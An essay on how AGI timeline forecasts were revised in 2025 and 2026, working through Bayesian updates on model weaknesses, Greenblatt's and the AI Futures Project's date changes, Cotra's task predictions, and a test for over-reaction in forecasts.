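Developers could also choose to slow down. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Weaknesses might then persist for more years, but the delay would not be evidence of whether they were training gaps or missing abilities. Lorica notes that companies might respond to a limit on pretraining by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which would speed up some repairs and delay others.

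### If the weakness survives

After the finding about research plans, the forecaster put the chance that AGI needs a new method at 52%. Suppose each generation has a 40% chance of removing the weakness if it is a training gap, but only a 10% chance if it is a missing ability, because somebody would first have to find a suitable method. For simplicity, suppose also that this ability is missing if and only if AGI needs a new method.

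These rates fit the record reasonably well. If 30% of new weaknesses are missing abilities, developers would remove about 71% of all weaknesses within four generations, or two years. The estimate for weaknesses found since 2024 was 78%, or around 50% after allowing for narrow successes.

The weakness survives one generation with a probability of 90% if the ability is missing and 60% if it is a training gap. Each survival therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (90/60):

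| Generations survived | Odds that AGI needs a new method | Probability | AGI by the end of 2030, ignoring the time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 52% | 32% |
| 1 | 1.60 | 62% | 28% |
| 2 | 2.40 | 71% | 25% |
| 3 | 3.60 | 78% | 23% |
| 4 | 5.40 | 84% | 20% |

The last column uses the original conditional forecasts of 50% and 15%. Four generations take until the end of 2028, when half of the forecast period is over. The forecaster had given AGI a 25% chance of arriving by that date if present methods are enough, and a 4% chance if a new one is needed. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chances for the remaining two years are 33% (25/75) and 11% (11/96), which lowers the forecast from 20% to about 15%. This five-point drop comes from the approaching deadline, which would lower the forecast even if nobody had tested a model on research plans.

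The table exaggerates the effect if this weakness could be an ordinary training gap even when AGI needs a new method for some other reason. If the chance of an ordinary gap in that case is 50%, a weakness that survives three generations raises the probability that AGI needs a new method to 70% instead of 78%.

Whether anybody tried to fix the weakness matters even more. Developers work hardest on problems that lose them customers and that they can score automatically. If nobody works on research plans, each generation might have only a 15% chance of closing a training gap. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06 (90/85), and three generations raise the probability from 52% to just 56%. Models could keep giving thin readings of poetry for many generations for the same reason. A weakness that survives after developers have publicly named it as a priority is much more worrying.

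A generation with unusually large improvements should count for more. If the next one brings twice as much progress as usual and the weakness persists, that counts as two generations, and the probability rises directly to 71%. Models from different companies in the same generation shouldn't count as separate attempts, because they have so much in common.

### If the weakness disappears

Suppose the next generation passes a held-out test, with tasks the developers have never seen. At the same rates, the chance of this result was 10% if the ability was missing and 40% if the weakness was a training gap. That ratio of 1/4 lowers the probability that AGI needs a new method from 52% to 21%, and raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from 32% to about 43%.

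Success on the published tasks can be much weaker evidence. Sotala is right that it would be "zero evidence" if developers have trained the model on those tasks. Such a model might have a 95% chance of passing whether or not it lacks a general ability, which would make the likelihood ratio 1.

Often nobody outside the company knows whether the developers used targeted training. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they did, and that otherwise the model is as likely to pass as on a held-out test. The model then has a 52.5% chance of passing if AGI needs a new method and a 67.5% chance if it doesn't. After a pass, the forecaster should lower the probability that AGI needs a new method from 52% to 45%, a much smaller change than the drop to 21%.

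The claim that a pass provides zero evidence is wrong for held-out tests if failure on the same tests would count against the models. For example, a critic might raise an estimate from 52% to 62% if the next generation failed, but leave it at 52% if it passed. If the chance of a pass is about 25%, the critic's average estimate after the test is 59.5%, when it should equal the starting estimate of 52%. The critic should either start at 59.5% or be willing to lower the estimate after a pass.

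Sotala avoids this mistake by applying the claim only to the tasks he listed. But a critic could easily stretch it to cover every success by assuming that developers must have trained on something similar. A tester can check this assumption by giving the model new versions of the task, or by comparing when the task became public with when the model was finished.

### Did o4-mini-high solve the sliding puzzle?

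Within days of Sotala's post, a reader gave the sliding puzzle to o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had released that day. It correctly answered 15 moves and, on request, gave a list of moves that appeared to be valid. When asked for a proof that no shorter solution exists, it replied that a breadth-first search had shown this. Such a search checks every position reachable in one move, then two, and so on until it finds the target. The reader suspected that the model had written and run a program to do this, and wasn't sure whether that was a full success. Sotala thought any method that gave the right result should count.

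The developers very likely did not train the model specifically on this puzzle, because they released the model almost immediately after Sotala published the puzzle. It was therefore effectively a held-out test, even though it was public.

How to interpret o4-mini-high's success depends on what the weakness was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already write a suitable program, but only after Sotala had asked it how to approach such puzzles in general. If the weakness was a failure to choose a good method without a hint, o4-mini-high seems to have overcome it. If it was a failure to keep track of pieces on a board, the success is no evidence either way, because the program avoided the problem. o4-mini-high also missed a short proof that only requires adding up how far each piece has to travel.

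It is reasonable to count the puzzle as solved when forecasting AGI, because an AGI could also run programs, but the solution should change the forecast only modestly. Programs that search through puzzle positions are common in programming courses, so choosing one is only a small sign of general ability. The o1 model, which is older than Sotala's post, also solved the puzzle this way, so part of the apparent improvement came from a gap in the original testing.

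### Deciding in advance what would count

Arguments like this are easier to settle before anybody knows the result, because afterwards a critic can dismiss a pass by saying the test was too easy, and an optimist can dismiss a failure by blaming the prompt.

Sotala's post quotes someone who had tried to avoid this. About two years earlier, this person had written ten logic puzzles and decided to "freak out" when language models solved them. DeepSeek's model solved two and o3-mini-high solved three. Setting the test in advance was a good start, but this person had never checked that people could solve all ten puzzles. They also had no plan for a middling score, though a model that solved seven ought to change somebody's mind a little.

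A commenter on the same post set a date instead. He thought much longer reasoning might eliminate the failures, and proposed checking whether Sotala's observations still held in late 2025, or perhaps the first half of 2026. A deadline like this prevents people from postponing a prediction forever, but he didn't say how many of the failures would have to remain for the observations to still hold.

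The forecaster worried about research plans could combine the two ideas. They might collect 20 unpublished experiments with surprising results and ask scientists to judge the revised plans without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. The forecaster could then write down that a model passes if the judges accept at least 16 of its plans, and that the test is fair only if human scientists reach the same score. A model that succeeds half the time would pass by luck less than 1% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would pass about 96% of the time. The forecaster would also write down the probability that AGI needs a new method, which is 21% if the next generation passes and 62% if it fails.

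The 20 experiments have to stay private, but testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer, who may keep them. It is safer to prepare a new set for each round. Three rounds would need 60 experiments, which is a lot of work, so the test may have to be smaller. Luck affects a smaller test more, so the two probabilities should then be closer to 52%.

The last step is to set a date for reviewing the forecast, such as the end of June 2027, or earlier if a new pretrained model comes out. Forecasters who reconsider only when a striking failure is in the news will hear about failures much more often than about old problems that have gone away.

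### Wyeth's bet with Kokotajlo

Cole Wyeth, a researcher who works on mathematical models of ideal agents, made this kind of commitment in public. In 2025 Wyeth increasingly suspected that much of the recent progress in language models was an illusion caused by developers tuning models to benchmarks. Models were still bad at the video game Pokémon without elaborate help, and had made few mathematical discoveries. Wyeth expected the problem to show up in METR's time horizons before they reached eight hours, and made a bet with Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* that those measurements would settle.

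METR's measure was a good choice because neither side controlled it and both had to accept the number it gave. METR also keeps many of its tasks private, which makes targeted training harder. However, one participant in the discussion worried that publicity would encourage companies to aim for longer horizons, which would make success weaker evidence of general ability.

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours settled the bet in early 2026. Wyeth conceded, having expected for a couple of months to lose, but was still surprised by the score. Kokotajlo was sorry to have been right and asked for the winnings to go to the charity GiveDirectly.

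Wyeth had started to change his mind before he lost the bet. In late 2025 he wrote that he had underestimated how far reasoning models could go, and that he might have been too hopeful to see how capable the companies were. He also thought he might be overreacting, since language models had still not produced any very convincing original insights. After losing, he considered very short timelines more likely than not, but still gave some probability to much later dates. He said the bet was not the main reason for this. He also turned to research that would produce results sooner.

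## How forecasters revised their dates after setbacks in 2025 and 2026

Few forecasters explain in detail why they change their minds, but Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research did so twice. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he moved his dates for automated AI research later, and in April 2026 he moved them earlier.

### Greenblatt's calculation after GPT-5

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought AI might progress very quickly that year, especially at programming tasks that software can check. Developers were greatly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, and several had begun training runs much larger than GPT-4's. He thought the best models might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes.

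In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the forecaster writes that GPT-5 fell short of his expectations but not of the trend. He puts the doubling time of the horizon at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, which makes progress about 56% faster than the historical rate (210/135 = 1.56). But a single jump with o3 could account for the extra speed, and none of the larger training runs had produced the leap he had thought possible.

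Greenblatt then estimated when AI could fully automate AI research and development. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5, that gives about five doublings by the start of 2028 and a horizon of about 80 hours, or two working weeks. But he thought automation would only start to speed up research substantially once models could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. At 170 days per doubling, that level was four years away.

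To meet that standard by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double every 96 days, and he gave this a 25% chance. Developers would then have a year left to automate first research engineering and then the rest of AI research. His median estimate for automating research engineering was around two years, though he expected it to take less time if progress had been that fast. He estimated that automating the rest would take roughly three months to a year and a half.

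He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. If the 15% came only from scenarios in which developers meet the month-long standard by 2028, their chance of completing both remaining steps within a year would have to be 60% (15/25). That seems too high given his own estimates, so part of the 15% presumably allows for a breakthrough that departs from the trend.

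### Why the nearer date moved more

Greenblatt lowered the forecast for 2029 by ten points and the forecast for 2033 by only five, because Greenblatt had mainly learned that a burst of very fast progress was not happening, and such a burst matters most for early dates.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the start of 2025 he gave the burst a 30% chance. Full automation would be 60% likely by 2029 and 80% likely by 2033 with the burst, and 10% and 37% likely without it. These numbers give his original forecasts of about 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. If the next eight months reduced the chance of a burst to 10%, those forecasts would fall to 15% and 41%.

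His actual figure for 2033 was 45%, and another of his arguments could explain the difference. A year of progress at or above the trend makes it less likely that AI is about to level off, which raises the probability for the later date. He thought this argument was reasonable but too weak to outweigh the disappointment.

He took ten percentage points from the years before 2029, moving five to 2029–2032 and five to later years or never.

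### Did he read too much into one release?

A reader of the post asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to a single model. OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to be cheap to run so that the company could undercut competitors, or might have preferred not to alarm the public while developing something better. If so, GPT-5 was a poor guide to what OpenAI could do.

The objection hardly affects Greenblatt's main calculation, which used the growth in horizons over the whole year. It is stronger against a side argument, in which he noted that GPT-5 probably was not built on a much better pretrained model and took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected little from further pretraining. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 suggests that there was still plenty to gain.

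His forecast of 170 days per doubling soon proved too slow. It implied a horizon of about 4.8 hours by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The horizon had therefore doubled about every 76 days since GPT-5, faster than the 96 days he had thought unlikely. Two noisy measurements six months apart can't establish a new trend, but they were a good reason for him to revisit his forecast.

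### Greenblatt's reversal in April 2026

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both performed better than he expected. He could have attributed that to ordinary variation between models, but Opus 4.6 then exceeded his expectations too.

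He had also seen AI agents complete software projects that would take people months or years, though these projects needed few new ideas and their results were easy and inexpensive to check. He had expected the time horizon on such work to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long. He wrote that he had overlooked how easy checks help both in training, where developers use them to improve the model, and on the job, where the model uses them to test its work and fix errors until it succeeds.

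Greenblatt still thought that models had poor judgement in many areas, and that it was improving much more slowly than their other abilities. When he tried to use them to automate safety research, they often made bad choices or rated a result as good when it wasn't. He moved his dates earlier anyway, because he now thought models could speed up a good deal of AI research despite this weakness.

The two revisions almost cancel out. Going from 25% to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of 0.53, and going from 15% to 26% takes one of about 2. The first revision may still have been reasonable given the evidence he had in August, even though he reversed it in April.

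### The AI Futures Project's evidence and its models

Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project also moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, but partly for a different kind of reason. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, by which they mean TED-AI, and most of their reasons. The table gives the main changes from 2025, together with the next one in April 2026:

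| Date | Forecaster | Median for AGI | Main reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | A large gap remains between passing benchmarks and automating real work | Argument |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the group's model, and "downlift" | Model and evidence |
| Aug 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 to end of 2029 | Broad agreement with Greenblatt | Evidence |
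| Nov 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 to 2030 | Events slower than in *AI 2027* | Evidence |
| Nov 2025 | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model | Model |
| Apr 2026 | Both | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding | Mostly evidence |

"Downlift" presumably refers to METR's trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down.

The group published its new model in December 2025. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, one of its corrections added one to two years to the forecast. The first model had left out the fact that improvements to AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so some of the help that AI gives them only keeps progress from slowing down.

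This correction would have been just as valid a year earlier, so although it shows that the old dates were too early, it isn't new evidence about language models. At least two of the four years in Lifland's move from 2031 to 2035 don't reflect bad news about the technology.

Several newspapers mistakenly compared the most likely year in the *AI 2027* scenario with a later result from the new model, as if both were the same kind of estimate. In the comments on the December model, one reader told the AI Futures Project that they trusted it less after the delay from 2027 to 2031. But Lifland's own median in April 2025, for a slightly more demanding coding milestone, was already 2030. Another reader, a physician, approved of the change because doctors also improve their models of patients' risks by finding a better structure as well as by collecting more cases.

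The shorter dates of April 2026 were based more on evidence. The AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It had added three new models to its data and switched to METR's revised set of tasks. Kokotajlo now thought horizons were doubling every 4 months, and Lifland thought every 4.5 months. Both had previously said 5.5 months.

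Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. At four months per doubling, that removes 1.6 doublings and makes his date about six months earlier, roughly a third of his total change. Because this cut rests on his impression of how capable the model is, outsiders can't check it as easily as a doubling time, which they can compare with METR's data.

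In August 2026 the dates hardly moved, although the method changed a great deal. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of forecasting the Automated Coder, one from AI companies' revenue and the other from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the companies' software engineers. In the simplest version of the uplift forecast, Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the uplift needed at 20, and assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

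Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer. This justifies slightly more confidence, but he chose the inputs to all three, and the group admits that existing views may have unconsciously influenced its choices.

### Wiblin's two accounts, and Metaculus

Forecasters as a group made a similar change in 2025. The Metaculus forecast for strong AGI was July 2031 at the start of the year, and Wiblin found that it had moved to November 2033 by January 2026.

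He explained that reasoning models such as o1 and o3 had at first made people very optimistic, because they hoped that training on mathematics and code would also make models better at messier work, such as organising an event. By late 2025 this had mostly not happened. Analysts had also concluded that over two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, which costs money on every question, and the world did not have enough chips to repeat that increase. Developers could not easily scale up reinforcement learning instead, because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right.

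Wiblin wasn't sure these arguments were correct. He said that whenever the returns from scaling up one thing fell, developers had found something else to scale up.

Six months later, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) called his earlier piece possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Programmers had discovered in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects on its own. As far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning. More training had made errors rare enough for people to delegate long tasks.

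He also partly withdrew the argument about cost. An analysis by Redwood Research found that a successful model run on METR's tasks still cost about 3% of what a person would charge. The models were thinking for much longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks, which would take a person longer too.

In July, Wiblin moved each of his dates for fully automated AI research one year earlier. In January he had said that he would be shocked to see it in 2027, that it was imaginable in 2028 and that it began to seem plausible in 2029 or 2030. He counted five developments in favour of an earlier date, including faster revenue growth and Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research. The main evidence against an earlier date was that models were still bad at messy real-world work.

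Wiblin describes GPT-5 as exactly on the existing trend in ability, although the public saw it as a massive flop. Anyone who moved their expected AGI date a year or more later because of that reaction did so without support from the measurements.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis of pretraining loss, made her views easier to check by publishing specific predictions. She ranked third among the 421 people who predicted 2025 AI progress in a survey at the end of 2024.

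The survey also shows that one year of benchmark scores gives little evidence about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. But people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. When both groups predict a year's scores equally well, the likelihood ratio between their timelines is about 1. The forecasters were much further off on revenue, expecting $16 billion for three leading companies when the figure was about $30 billion.

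In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported that year would be 24 hours. She named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of December, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She gave near-full automation of AI research a 10% chance of happening in 2026.

By early March, she already thought her forecast of the time horizon was too low. She scored the tasks on 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models:

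| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film good enough for a festival: not done |
| Game design | Make a basic visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent long game: not done |
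| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: done in spirit |

Planned Obsolescence (2026) concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than Cotra had predicted. A simple count gives this some support, but only if two doubtful successes are included. Her probabilities implied about five successes by the end of the year, and about 60% of the forecast period had passed, so a steady pace would have produced three. There were four with the doubtful ones, a third more than expected, but only two without them, a third fewer.

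The results by area are more informative than the total. AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's predictions, while progress in organising and video was roughly on track. Cotra thought that unreliability and poor judgement would cause serious trouble in a project as large as a wedding. Greenblatt found similar faults when he tried to automate research.

Cotra did not think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for extreme milestones such as automated AI research. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. This seems right, since an Olympiad problem and a research programme have too little in common for early success at one to imply equally early success at the other.

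### Revisions since the autumn's mathematical results

The largest recent revision came on 10 November 2026 and had little to do with mathematics. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

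They revised their dates because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly due to AI. They calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. If the estimate is right, a large revision makes sense, because AI that speeds up AI research brings every later milestone closer. But the estimate is very uncertain, and if nostalgebraist is right about what caused the speed-up, the revision is much less justified. The group published quickly and acknowledged that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were unlikely to change the main conclusions.

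The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed ten days later. It raised a betting market's probability that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50% within about a week. A move from 5% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 19. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low. He also thought that a 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days was too high, and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low to make sense.

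Forecasters disagree about what such proofs imply for AGI. In July, Wiblin was slightly surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics, and decided to assume that it would become superhuman at it. On that assumption, the autumn's results should change an AGI timeline very little. But he said he would change his mind if models started to have great flashes of insight, and the Riemann proof may include one. Alpöge wrote that fellow mathematicians would "fall out of their chairs" at a single suggestion from Claude about the length of a chain of constructions.

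Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI itself. If so, the proofs should change forecasts of when AI research will be automated more than forecasts of when TED-AI will arrive, because TED-AI must also match experts at work that is hard to test.

### A test for over-reaction

Good forecasting should produce some movement, even though forecasts that move later and then earlier again look suspicious. In 2021, the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a way to tell when forecasts move too much.

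Let p be the forecaster's probability that something will happen. The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and it is zero at 0% and 100%. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, the following holds on average:

sum of squared changes in p = fall in p(1 − p)

For example, suppose someone at 50% is about to receive evidence that will move them to either 60% or 40%, with equal chances. The squared change will be 0.1², or 0.01. Their uncertainty, p(1 − p), will also fall by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. The rule follows from the conservation of expected evidence, which requires the average new probability to equal the old one. The expected squared change and the expected fall in uncertainty therefore both equal the average of the new p² minus the old p².

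A forecaster might go from 25% to 10%, up to 30%, back to 10%, and finally to 25% again. The squared changes are 0.0225, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.0225, which add up to a total movement of 0.125. The uncertainty is 0.1875 at both the start and the end, so all these changes have brought the forecaster no closer to an answer. For a forecaster who starts at 25%, the total movement should average only 0.1875 by the time the answer is known.

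One series like this is a warning and not proof, because the rule is about averages and evidence can really point one way and then the other. Carlsmith's limit on how often a probability should grow can be used to estimate how unusual this would be. A rational forecaster at 10% has at most a 33% chance of ever reaching 30% and a 40% chance of ever reaching 25%. The same limit, applied to the probability that the event won't happen, allows at most an 83% chance of the first fall and a 78% chance of the second. Multiplying these four limits gives at most about a 9% chance of the whole series. Several in a hundred careful forecasters might therefore follow such a path, and people would write about those forecasters rather than the others.

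A forecast can also show extra movement when the forecaster changes their model. Correcting an error moves the probability without new evidence, so the series may fail the test even if the forecaster didn't over-react to news. Anyone applying the test should therefore check the reasons for each change, or average the results over many forecasters and questions.

Greenblatt's series of 25%, 15% and 26% has moved by about 0.022, even though his uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192. But a rational forecaster could go this far down and back up about half the time, so the movement is no reason to accuse him of over-reacting. The test requires a probability for a fixed deadline, so it can't use the medians that Metaculus and the AI Futures Project publish. Forecasters who want to check their own record later will need to write down at least one such probability each time they make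 a forecast.

A forecast can also become more uncertain for good reasons. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast. The group replied that the forecast should narrow on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily widen if the dates moved later, because later dates would spread the probability over more years.

### Which revisions held up

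Forecasters who moved their dates later in 2025 relied on several arguments, some of which have held up much better than others. The arguments that longer thinking would make AI too expensive and that pretraining could bring little further improvement have mostly failed. Greenblatt's forecast of slower growth in time horizons proved wrong within six months. The move to earlier dates in April 2026 looks better, since most of the evidence since then has supported it.

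Two other forecasts from that period also seem to have underestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By July they had raised this to about 75%. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected AI to make research engineering at leading companies perhaps twice as fast by early 2027. Kwa's estimate suggests that AI had already done so by July 2026.

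The argument about messy work has held up best. Wiblin describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI manager based on Claude had run for about three months. The AI handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning, and the shop's bank balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of the rent. On AA-Briefcase, a test of month-long office projects, the best model met every requirement about 3% of the time.

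Models are improving at poorly specified tasks, but nobody has a good way to compare how fast they are improving at these and at well-specified tasks, so it is unclear whether the gap is closing. People outside AI companies also don't know how much training on checkable tasks helps with other tasks, or how many human skills AI needs before it can automate AI research. Even after AI automates that research, a shortage of computing power might limit the gains.

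It is also too early to know whether full automation will arrive by the end of 2028, and either outcome would be compatible with both the 15% and 26% forecasts. Some evidence should come sooner. Greenblatt expected it to be clear by the middle of 2027 that Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early that year was wrong. Wiblin would revise his timeline substantially if AI-run shops began to turn a profit and compete with human managers.
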